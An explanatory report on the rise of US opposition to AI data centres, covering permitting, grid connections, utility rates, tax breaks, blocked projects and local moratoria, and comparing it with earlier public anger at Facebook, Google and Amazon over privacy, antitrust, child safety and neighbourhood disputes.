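# The public backlash against AI data centres and how it compares with earlier anger at technology platforms

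## What is an AI data centre, and who decides whether one is built?

A data centre is a building full of computers that store and process data. The internet has relied on them for decades. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, demand for artificial intelligence led the largest technology companies to build far bigger ones. Between 2024 and 2026, opposition to them in the United States grew from scattered planning disputes into an issue in the midterm elections. Levy noted in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (2026) that the term "data centre" was still new to most people in 2024.

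A data centre contains racks of servers and equipment for storing data and moving it between machines. Conventional centres rely mostly on general-purpose processors, while AI centres add large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which carry out many calculations at once. These AI centres handle training, in which a model learns from very large quantities of data, and inference, in which the finished model answers users' requests.

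AI data centres need so much power because of their chips. In early 2025, server processors were rated at 150 to 350 watts and advanced GPUs at 350 to 700 watts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). Training keeps GPUs close to their maximum power for long stretches. In one test, a machine with eight GPUs drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a large model, about as much as six or seven average American homes. A large AI centre holds thousands of these machines.

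Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat, and chips slow down when they get too hot. Operators chill the air in the room or pipe cold liquid close to the chips. Many then release the heat by evaporating water in cooling towers, which saves electricity but uses up water. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) puts cooling at about 40% of a typical centre's electricity and the computers at roughly half. The newest sites appear to be more efficient. For hyperscalers (the companies that build at the largest scale, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft), *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) assumes by default that a whole site's peak power draw is only about 1.2 times that of its computers. Batteries and diesel or gas generators provide backup power if the grid fails.

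### How large they are

The industry measures a data centre by its electric power, since power limits how many chips a site can run. The usual unit is the megawatt, which is one million watts. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. The common threshold for calling a facility "hyperscale" is 100 megawatts, which could power about 80,000 American households.

Meta's Prometheus site began in 2017 as a conventional data centre and had 319 megawatts of capacity before Meta converted it to AI work in early 2025, GlobeSt reported in *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). That was large for a conventional data centre. The biggest AI campus running in November 2026, which Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts for its computers alone, by Epoch AI's estimate. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts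 on average. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is due to reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and chip counts, and expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Megawatts measure how fast a site can draw electricity. Its annual use is measured in terawatt-hours, each a billion kilowatt-hours, and can't be calculated from capacity alone because centres reserve more capacity than they use. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that average use is around half of the grid connection, though they add that good records are lacking. A project reported as "one gigawatt" may therefore draw 500 megawatts on an average day.

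The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study multiplies the number of servers that manufacturers ship by the power each server draws, then adds cooling and other overheads. It estimates that US data centres of all kinds used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Its central projection for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8%, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, bases its estimate on construction projects instead of shipments and arrives at a similar range of 9% to 17%. The agreement offers some reassurance, but the Berkeley model does not account for the possibility that the grid cannot supply the power in time. Goldman Sachs estimated in May 2026 that only 50% to 60% of the capacity planned for the next one to two years would open on schedule.

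Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta's own forecasts at the end of October 2026 and got $720–740 billion in capital spending for the year. Amazon forecast about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. These totals cover everything the four firms build and buy, including Amazon's warehouses, but most of the money goes to computing.

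### Land, zoning and permits

No single authority approves a data centre. Suppose a developer wants to build a 500-megawatt campus on farmland outside a small town. Such sites are common, according to Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the US are coming to rural areas* (2026). The developer first makes a private deal with the landowners, often under a non-disclosure agreement. It may ask local officials to sign one too, which stops them from naming the company or describing its plans. The law firm Nixon Peabody, in *Data center siting strategies* (2026), advised developers to check their agreements for conflicts with a new federal survey that would make a centre's electricity use and floor area public. Residents have no say in the sale and may not hear of it until the developer applies to build.

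The developer applies to the town or county, where officials check whether the zoning code allows a data centre on that land. If it does, the developer can build "by right", meaning the plans must meet the rules but no elected body has to vote on the use. Otherwise, the developer must ask the council or county board to rezone the land or grant a conditional use permit, which can carry conditions such as a noise limit. By-right projects have become rare, according to Procore, a construction software company, though procedures vary a good deal from place to place.

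This is the public's best chance to influence the decision. A rezoning normally requires public notice and a hearing before the vote, and residents who lose can go to court or vote the council out. Trade unions whose members build data centres also speak in favour at hearings. A council can also pass a moratorium, which temporarily stops data centres from being approved or built. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), a guide for people who want to stop or restrict construction, therefore starts with what local governments can do.

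Some data centres can be built without a rezoning decision. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was built on 1,200 acres already zoned for industrial use, so the city held no rezoning hearings, according to the investment firm MMCG Invest.

Our developer may also need permits from state agencies, for instance to drill wells or to run generators that pollute the air. State law can require public notice for these permits too. In New Mexico the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, challenged well permits for Project Jupiter, a data centre complex, arguing that the state had ignored its own notice rules. Governors can also stop construction across a state by withholding these permits. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York suspended state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres for up to a year.

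### The grid connection

The developer also applies to the local electric utility for power, often well before the council votes. The existing system could carry the extra demand for most hours of the year, so the utility's engineers study whether the new customer would endanger supply in the few hours when the system is most strained, typically on the hottest summer afternoons and coldest winter nights. If it would, the customer waits until the utility or others have built the missing power plants, lines or substations, which usually takes several years longer than building the data centre. Streets.mn's *The Business of Building Data Centers* (2026), an account from the developer's perspective, describes a waiting list for the studies as well.

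In much of the country, a regional grid operator sits above the utility. The largest is PJM, which runs the grid and the power market in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees these operators, except in most of Texas. In June 2026 it ordered them to show that their rules for connecting very large customers were adequate, or to propose new ones.

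Residents get no hearing on the connection request, but they can object later if the project needs a new transmission line or power plant, because those require separate approval. Politicians can step in sooner, as Governor Greg Abbott of Texas did in August 2026 when he ordered a pause until officials had audited every data centre seeking a connection to the state's main grid.

A developer who does not want to wait can build a power plant on the site. Lawson and colleagues cite a count in which about a quarter of planned data centre capacity relied on on-site power, but only about two gigawatts of it was running by mid-2026. Developers still normally buy power from the local utility.

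### The utility regulator and the household bill

The state's utility commission decides what the utility may charge. In the early 1900s the states gave each utility a monopoly in its own territory. In return, the utility has to serve everyone there at rates the state approves. Under this arrangement a data centre is another customer, though a very large one, so the commission seldom votes on whether it should exist. The commission rules on what the utility can spend and how to divide the cost among ratepayers, the people and businesses who pay the utility's rates.

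Many commissions now set a large-load tariff, a separate set of charges and contract terms for very large customers. Ohio's commission, for example, makes data centres pay for 85% of the energy they have signed up for even if they never use it, according to Foley & Lardner's *Navigating State Legislation for Building and Operating Data Centers*. The proceedings that set these tariffs are public, though slow and technical. Residents can send comments, and consumer advocates can take part as formal parties. Governors appoint the commissioners in most states, and voters elect them in some.

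A household's bill is the rate multiplied by the amount of electricity it uses. Part of the rate pays for generating the electricity. In states with competitive markets, plant owners bid to supply it, and customers' rates reflect the resulting wholesale price. In other states the utility owns the plants and recovers their cost through rates.

Some regions charge separately for capacity. The capacity price is what power plant owners receive for promising that their plants will be available in a future year, whether or not they are needed. PJM sets this price by auction, using demand forecasts. Where a utility owns its plants, there is usually no separate capacity price, and the generation charge includes the cost of keeping the plants ready.

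The rest mostly pays for the high-voltage transmission lines that carry power over long distances and the distribution lines that deliver it locally. Federal regulators set the wholesale charges for transmission, while state or local regulators handle distribution. There may also be a few smaller items, such as help for poorer customers.

Regulators aim to set rates that cover a utility's costs. For example, a utility with costs of $1 billion a year and sales of 10 billion kilowatt-hours has to collect an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre raises sales to 12 billion kilowatt-hours and adds $100 million in costs, the average rate falls to about 9.2 cents. If it adds $300 million, the average rate rises to about 10.8 cents. People disagree about which of these has happened in practice.

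### Sales tax and property tax

Tax is the last big item, and state and local governments both decide it. Buyers pay sales tax when they make a purchase, and most of the money goes to the state. Owners pay property tax every year to local government, and it helps fund schools, roads and police. Property tax applies to land and buildings and, in many states, to the equipment inside them.

Sales tax on equipment is a bigger expense for a data centre than for most businesses, because servers make up most of the cost and wear out or become outdated after five or six years in ordinary cloud computing, and often after three in AI centres. Walczak calculated in *State Taxation of Data Centers* that a $1 billion data centre paying the average combined state and local rate of 7.52% would owe $58.3 million in its first year and $9.7 million in each later year. Walczak writes for the Tax Foundation,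 a think tank that opposes sales taxes on business equipment.

Most states waive sales tax for data centres through exemptions passed by the legislature. These usually carry conditions, and any project that meets them qualifies without a separate vote. Texas, for instance, exempts a data centre from local sales tax if it brings $500 million in investment, 40 jobs and a contract for at least 20 megawatts of transmission capacity. A wider range of projects qualifies for the exemption from state sales tax. Opponents of an exemption therefore have to persuade the state government, and some governors have recently halted exemptions for new projects.

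A property tax abatement, by contrast, is commonly a deal over one project, which a city or county approves at a public meeting. According to MMCG Invest, Abilene gave up 85% of the property tax on the Stargate campus in exchange for $3.5 billion in investment and about 357 jobs. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the country's densest clusters of data centres, still taxes their computers, on half their value in the first year and a tenth from the fifth year on. A county like Loudoun can collect tax from a project even when the state has waived its own, so the two governments may have different reasons to want it. Whether either government gains overall is disputed.

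## What were people angry with technology platforms about before the AI boom?

Amazon, Google and Meta had drawn public anger for years before they began building data centres for AI. Critics objected to them mainly as platform companies, whose online services connect large numbers of users. This anger is usually called the techlash. The word goes back at least to November 2013, when Adrian Wooldridge used "tech-lash" in The Economist to predict that the public would turn on Silicon Valley's billionaires as it had turned on bankers after the financial crisis. The term became common about four years later, after reports of Russian propaganda on Facebook during the 2016 presidential election, and Oxford Dictionaries shortlisted it as a word of the year for 2018.

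By 2018, the word "techlash" covered a wide range of complaints. Vanian (2018), in *How Data Privacy Blunders and Conspiracy Theories Helped Fuel the 'Techlash'*, listed smartphone addiction, privacy failures and a growth-at-all-costs mentality, and described complaints that YouTube steered viewers towards conspiracy videos. Vanian also cited polling in which 67% of people distrusted Facebook and 56% distrusted Google, while 77% trusted their bank. The pollster attributed a similar figure for news websites to how the sites handle personal data, so the Facebook figure may reflect the same fairly narrow worry. The word kept its wide meaning in later use. According to Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), Tom Wheeler's 2023 book *Techlash* predicted that the public would demand protection from both consumer harms and anti-competitive practices.

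### Privacy and Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, built the quiz as a Facebook app and paid about 270,000 people a few dollars each to take it. Facebook then let apps collect information about users' friends, such as the pages they had liked, unless the friends had blocked this in their settings, so the app collected data on as many as 87 million people. According to *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026), Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, which used it to build psychological profiles of voters for targeted advertising, including in the 2016 presidential election.

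Facebook defended itself by saying that Kogan had broken its rules by passing the data on. That was true, but Facebook itself had offered developers access to friends' data. It announced in 2014 that it would end this access, and gave existing apps another year. When a newspaper reported the transfer in December 2015, Facebook asked for the data to be deleted but did not tell the people affected. They found out in 2018, after a whistleblower, Christopher Wylie, went to the press.

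It is doubtful that the profiles changed any votes. Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that the firm had mostly used widely available techniques, and that some of the firm's staff had doubts about them. But people could object to the data collection without believing it had decided an election.

Critics wanted companies to ask people before taking their data, and wanted penalties large enough to hurt. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy settlement. The fine was a record for a privacy case and equalled about 9% of the company's 2018 revenue. Facebook also had to set up a privacy committee on its board. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal, partly because it let Facebook keep collecting data for advertising largely as before. A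 court approved the deal in 2020, but Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, is still arguing over who enforces it. In November 2026 the company's lawyer told a federal judge that only the court had jurisdiction, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

The largest penalty from the Cambridge Analytica scandal came eight years after it broke. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's unfair practices law more than 43 million times. The case concerned what Facebook had told people about how it handled data, misinformation and hate speech. At up to $5,000 per violation the total came to $219.5 billion, which the judge cut to $25 billion, with 15% interest a year until Meta pays. *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion penalty* (Vanian, 2026) reported that Meta's chief legal officer said the company was confident of winning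 on appeal. Most of the states that settled with Meta over child safety that August had also settled their Cambridge Analytica claims, for a combined $459 million, according to *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026). New Mexico's award is far larger than theirs, although the state has only about two million people, so it would be unwise to assume Meta will pay the $25 billion.

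The European Union had already adopted a general privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, in 2016. It took effect in May 2018, two months after Wylie's disclosures. Under the regulation, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data. People can ask to see the data a company holds on them and, in many cases, have it deleted. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion under the law for sending Europeans' data to the United States without adequate protection.

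Meta has always replied to the wider charge that advertising pays for a service people get free. In late 2023 it began giving users in Europe a choice between accepting personalised advertising and paying about €10 a month to avoid it. The European Commission ruled in 2025 that this choice broke a newer EU competition law, because Meta had not offered a free version that used less personal data, and fined the company €200 million.

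### Market power when the service is free

American courts have for decades judged monopolies largely by whether they raise prices or reduce output. Harm is hard to identify by that test when nobody pays to search Google or join Facebook.

One complaint was that users had to give up their data and attention to use the platforms. A platform without serious rivals can collect more data or show more advertisements, and people will put up with it because they have nowhere better to go. MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims* (2026) reports that Facebook users have sued, arguing that its monopoly allowed it to take personal data without compensation. The argument is coherent but hard to prove, since nobody knows what a competing social network would have offered for the same data.

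The other answer concerns advertisers, who do pay. A monopolist can overcharge them for space or take a larger cut from the websites that sell it. Macpherson (2026) argued in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too* that consumers then face higher prices for goods and more barriers to news. Macpherson works for Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that was disappointed by the outcome of the ad tech case. Lawyers can at least measure advertising fees, and the government relied heavily on them in its cases against Google.

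The Department of Justice sued Google in October 2020 over its payments to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google paid Apple, Samsung and others more than $26 billion for this in 2021. It argued that people choose Google because it works best, and that anyone can switch in a few taps. There is some support for this from Firefox, where many users went back to Google after the browser made Yahoo its default in 2014. But on Microsoft's Edge browser, most searches stay with Bing, the default. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta accepted that Google had built the best search engine, but ruled that it had kept its monopoly illegally. He also found that Google could raise the price of search advertisements without worrying about competitors.

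The government asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser and end the payments. Mehta refused both requests in September 2025. His order bans exclusive deals and makes Google share some search data with rivals, but lets it keep paying for default placement. He gave weight to competition from AI chatbots, which had barely existed when the case began.

Both sides appealed. Google told the court that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The states want the court to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. Without a ban, they argued, Google would stay "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google and the Justice Department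 asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

**Google advertising technology.** A second case, filed in January 2023, concerns the software that fills advertising space on other companies' websites. When someone opens a news page, the publisher's ad server offers the space for sale, an exchange holds an auction among advertisers, and the winner's advertisement appears. Google owns the leading ad server and the leading exchange, and also runs tools for advertisers who bid. Its exchange typically kept about 20% of each sale.

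In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally tied its ad server to its ad exchange. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026) describes policies that favoured Google's exchange, including "Last Look", which let it see the best rival bid before making its own. Google argued that publishers and advertisers had plenty of other options and that its tools worked well together.

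The government wanted Google to sell its ad exchange and ad server. In September 2026 Judge Brinkema instead ordered changes to how Google runs them, calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complained that two judges had now found Google guilty of breaking the law and left it with the means to do so again. Vaheesan's employer, the Open Markets Institute, had filed briefs supporting the government. The complaint fairly describes what the government asked for and did not get, but it doesn't show that milder orders will fail. The advertising order is too recent for anyone to know whether it will work.

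The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and WhatsApp for about $19 billion in 2014. The agency argued that Facebook had bought companies it feared it could not beat, and cited a 2008 email in which Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that "it is better to buy than compete". It wanted the company to sell both.

The central question in the case was which companies Meta competes with. The FTC defined the market as "personal social networking services", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube. Meta answered that its apps no longer fit that description. It told the appeals court that posts by friends make up less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5% on Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). When TikTok briefly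 went offline in the United States in January 2025, use of Facebook and Instagram jumped, as one would expect if people treat the apps as substitutes.

In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta because the FTC had not proved, as it had to, that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the ruling. The decision did not settle whether Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp had harmed competition ten years earlier. The FTC asked the appeals court in October 2026 to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce has urged the court not to.

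### Harm to children

Parents had worried about screen time for years, but the complaint gained force in September 2021. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave the Wall Street Journal internal research, including a slide stating that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that on most other questions more of the struggling girls thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. Because the research relied on teenagers' own beliefs about Instagram's effects, it was weak evidence that Instagram caused harm, but much better evidence that the company knew of a possible problem.

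Dozens of states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep young people hooked and had misled the public about the risks. They also accused it of collecting data from children under 13 without proper parental consent, according to Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). The first trial opened in California on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later.

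The settlement limits teenagers to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram unless a parent agrees to more, and blocks their access from midnight to 6am. Meta will mute most notifications during school hours, hide the number of likes on posts and check ages more thoroughly. An independent auditor will report to the states. The time limits don't cover direct messages, according to Meta (2026).

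The well-known figure of $18 billion combines two deals Meta made. Its deal with 47 states, Washington, D.C. and three US territories is worth up to about $17 billion, and its separate deal with Texas is worth about $1 billion. Meta has committed to roughly $12.7 billion of the total over ten years. That is about $1.3 billion a year, less than 1% of what it expected to spend on buildings, chips and other equipment in 2026. Meta would pay the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and each pay the states a matching sum. Meta's own daily limit would then fall to one hour per app.

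Meta defends this condition by arguing that restricting teenagers on one app just sends them to another. That may well be right, and it also suits Meta, which would lose users to any rival without the same limits. Keller found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok then made a similar arrangement with Alabama, which will receive $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle.

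Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement ended the multistate trial with no verdict on whether Meta's design harmed children. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, found advocates divided. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, said the deal had many of the protections it wanted. Others objected that the states had used a private agreement to obtain speech restrictions that would have been unconstitutional as laws.

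Florida refused to sign, and its attorney general accused the other states of settling for "peanuts". New Mexico had sued Meta separately in December 2023, accusing it of exposing children to sexual exploitation. It won a judgment of $942 million, according to the case briefing *State of New Mexico v. Meta*. *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES* notes that individuals and school districts are still suing.

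### Buses, a campus and a headquarters

Some people were angry about how the companies affected their neighbourhoods. These disputes involved far less money than the court cases, but they were more like the fights over data centres because residents were objecting to something in their own streets.

In December 2013 protesters in San Francisco's Mission District surrounded a private bus taking Google employees to work in Silicon Valley. Google, Apple and others ran fleets of these buses, which used city bus stops without paying. Rents and evictions were rising, and the protesters blamed well-paid technology workers who could now live in the city and work 40 miles away. They wanted the companies to pay for the stops and the city to protect tenants. The companies replied that the buses kept thousands of cars off the road.

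Both things could be true, but the city settled only the smaller question of whether the coaches could use its stops. In January 2014 it approved a trial that let them use a limited number of stops for a fee, initially $1 each time a coach stopped. California law limited the fee to covering the city's costs, so the money could not go towards housing. Google separately gave $6.8 million for free public transport for low-income young people. The coaches kept running under a permanent permit scheme.

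Campaigners in Berlin got more of what they wanted. In 2016 Google announced a campus for start-ups in a former electrical substation in Kreuzberg, a district with a long tradition of left-wing protest. Google said it wanted to support local founders, but opponents expected the campus to push up rents and drive out small businesses, and some also objected to Google's data collection. They held regular demonstrations and briefly occupied the building in September 2018. In October Google gave up the plan and handed the space to two social organisations, with rent paid for five years, though it denied that the protests had dictated its decision.

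The largest of these disputes was over a second headquarters for Amazon. The company invited cities to compete for it in 2017 and received 238 bids, many from officials who had signed non-disclosure agreements. In November 2018 it chose northern Virginia and Long Island City, in the New York borough of Queens. Each would get 25,000 jobs with an average salary above $150,000.

New York's offer came to about $2.8 billion, which most people rounded up to $3 billion:

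| Source | What Amazon would receive | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| State | Tax credits tied to jobs created | up to $1.2 billion |
| State | Grant towards construction | up to $325 million |
| City | Tax credits for jobs outside the main business districts | about $897 million |
| City | Property tax relief on new buildings | about $386 million |

That is roughly $112,000 per job. Virginia had offered $550 million for the same number of jobs, or $22,000 each, with up to $23 million more from Arlington County. Opponents asked why one of the world's richest companies needed the money. They also objected to the secrecy and to a state planning process that would have bypassed a city council vote. Unions wanted Amazon to stop resisting attempts to organise its workers.

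Supporters rightly pointed out that most of the $2.8 billion was tax breaks Amazon would get only if it came, so cancelling the deal would not free up $2.8 billion for schools or the subway. The city's share came from existing programmes open to any company that qualified. The state forecast $27 billion in tax revenue over 25 years, but only the revenue from jobs that would have gone elsewhere without the subsidy counts as a gain from it.

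Amazon withdrew on 14 February 2019, blaming state and local politicians who opposed its presence. A Siena College poll that week had found that 56% of New York voters supported the deal and 36% opposed it. But the State Senate's leader had just nominated an opponent, Senator Michael Gianaris, to a board whose members could each veto the state's part of the plan. That December Amazon leased office space in Manhattan for 1,500 employees, without special incentives. Opponents took this as proof that the company would have come anyway, but it had originally promised 25,000 jobs.

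## How did scattered planning disputes become a national movement?

Data centres had already caused a few local fights before Amazon abandoned its plans in Queens. In 2014 residents of Prince William County, Virginia, organised against a power line intended for an Amazon data centre. In 2018 Apple dropped plans for a data centre at Athenry, in the west of Ireland, after a handful of objectors had delayed it for three years with planning appeals and court cases. Few people outside these areas noticed, but opponents across the United States later raised many of the same complaints.

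### Disputes before the AI boom

Google has run data centres in The Dalles, an Oregon city of about 16,000 people, since 2006. In 2021 it wanted to build two more, and The Oregonian newspaper asked the city how much water the existing ones used. The city refused to say, arguing that the figure was Google's trade secret. When the district attorney ordered it to release the records, the city sued the newspaper, and Google agreed to pay the city's legal costs.

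The city dropped the lawsuit in December 2022 and released the figures. Google had used about 355 million gallons of water in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total and nearly three times as much as five years earlier. The city had a reasonable argument to make in public, because Google had by then agreed to pay for $28.5 million of work on the city's water system, but the lawsuit gave residents cause to suspect something worse.

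Meta's plan for Zeewolde, a Dutch town east of Amsterdam, was much larger. The company wanted 166 hectares of farmland for a data centre that would use about 1.4 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as 460,000 Dutch households. Officials negotiated under a code name. Opponents did not want farmland and scarce wind power to go to Facebook. The council approved the plan in December 2021, but the national government owned part of the site and the Senate pressed it not to sell. Meta suspended the project in March 2022, shortly after a party that opposed it came first in the local election, and abandoned it that summer.

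Julia Rone's 2024 study of Dutch opposition drew on 111 regional newspaper articles and on interviews with politicians and activists. Rone identified nine main topics of concern, according to *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026), so the Dutch disputes were already about much more than electricity. In response, the national government has since January 2024 allowed developers to build data centres of more than 10 hectares and 70 megawatts in only two parts of the country, both of which already had some.

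In Dublin, the grid operator, EirGrid, restricted data centres because it feared blackouts. Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, and most of them are around the capital. In late 2021 EirGrid in effect stopped offering them new connections there, and it expected the pause to last until 2028. The Irish regulator replaced the pause with a national policy in December 2025. A new data centre can now connect if it provides generators or batteries to match its own demand, and it must eventually cover 80% of its annual use with new renewable power from Ireland.

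The Digital Gateway, also in Prince William County, was the American dispute that most resembled what came later. In December 2023, after a hearing that ran through the night, the county board rezoned about 2,100 acres beside the Manassas battlefield so that two developers, QTS and Compass, could build as many as 37 data centres. Many of the landowners wanted to sell, but other residents objected to the noise, the strain on the grid and the damage to historic land. They had filed at least three lawsuits by early 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. The county's circuit court dismissed one in October 2024, but in August 2025 it voided the rezoning in another because the county had not advertised the hearing properly. The developers appealed, but residents had stalled the $24.7 billion project, at least for a time.

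### Counting the blocked and delayed projects

The most widely quoted figures on the opposition come from Data Center Watch. Its first report, which covered May 2024 to March 2025, put the value of blocked or delayed projects at $64 billion. For all of 2025, Data Center Watch counted at least 48 projects worth $156 billion, although its *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* also gives $152 billion. Its *Q1 2026* report counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in that quarter alone. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

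Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI security firm. It has described itself as a consultancy that helps clients "identify and evaluate political risks" to large data centres, and sells its detailed reports. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) noted that 10a Labs works for AI and technology companies, and that language models and human analysts compiled the first report. A firm that sells warnings about political risk has some reason to overcount opposition, though no obvious reason to favour the opponents.

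"Blocked" means that local authorities refused a permit or that the developer withdrew in response to opposition. "Delayed" means that opposition, a lawsuit or a longer review has disrupted the schedule but the developer is still trying to build. This second definition is loose enough to include approved projects. Powhatan County, Virginia, approved a $3 billion campus by three votes to two in October 2024, but Data Center Watch still listed it as delayed in March 2025, partly because opponents could fight the substation and power lines it needed. A few of the disputes began well before May 2024. One listed project, in Oregon, ended in July 2023 after voters recalled two officials who had backed it.

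The dollar totals depend heavily on a few very large projects. Of the $18 billion that Data Center Watch counted as blocked in its first report, $14 billion was a single proposal near Phoenix, Arizona. The developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar project in the same area three months later, this time with the mayor's support. The Digital Gateway made up more than half of the $46 billion in delayed projects. The number of projects is a better guide to the trend, but it partly reflects the building boom, since more proposals create more chances for a dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that in the second quarter of 2025 opponents had blocked or delayed two-thirds of the projects that Data Center Watch was tracking. A year later, the affected projects amounted to more than half of those it had newly begun to track. The two shares are not strictly comparable, but they give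 no sign that each new proposal had become more likely to be blocked or delayed.

Opposition is only one reason for delay. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reported a forecast by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30% to 50% of the 140 data centres due to open in 2026 would be late or might never open. Sightline blamed power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as well as local opposition. Data Center Watch itself warned that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape".

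Outright cancellations are rarer but have increased. Sightline had only nine in its database in February 2026, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Another research firm, Relae, found that community pushback had stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, compared with seven a year earlier (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026). Local governments refused seven of the 16 and ruled out four more through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae valued the 16 projects at $64 billion. Data Center Watch's first total was also $64 billion, but it covered almost a year and consisted mostly of delays.

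### Local moratoria

Nobody keeps an official register of local moratoria, and private counts differ enormously. At the end of June 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reported over 300 temporary or permanent bans since 2023. A month later the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, counted just 54 local moratoria, according to S&P Global. The National League of Cities counted 76 in August, even including failed attempts, and Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) said the true number was probably higher. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) put the number at 632 in September. In October, Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gave a lower figure.

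Different search methods probably explain much of the gap. Adhikari's figure comes from GatherGov, a company that monitors the meetings and minutes of more than 9,000 local governments, so it can include small townships that never make the news. The counts also depend on what qualifies as a ban. One tracker listed 69 places in April 2026, but that total included proposals and expired bans. Tom's Hardware reported that only 50 had a temporary ban in force and another four had a permanent one. Several hundred local governments had probably adopted some kind of pause by the autumn of 2026.

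The timing of the moratoria is much clearer than their total number. *Moratorium Nation*, an online inventory, records a few on cryptocurrency mining in Washington state in 2018, then almost nothing until the end of 2023. Adoptions rose sharply in 2025 and far more steeply in early 2026, as developers proposed large campuses in places with no zoning rules for them. Adoptions continued after the midterm elections. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 on 9 November 2026 to extend its moratorium until June 2027.

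These bans have so far stopped very little construction. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported that they had delayed 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027. One reason is that most of the bans are in metropolitan areas, according to Tilton's (2026) *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, while two-thirds of new data centres are going to rural ones.

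Another reason is that many councils now act before anyone has proposed a data centre. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes several cases. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighbouring towns. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre just across the state line in Minnesota. Independence County, Arkansas, also had no proposal, but adopted a moratorium through the end of 2031 because of its limited water supply. These moratoriums delay no project that a researcher could count, but they may still persuade developers to look elsewhere, so the figure of three delayed projects probably understates the effect.

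### How the opposition spread

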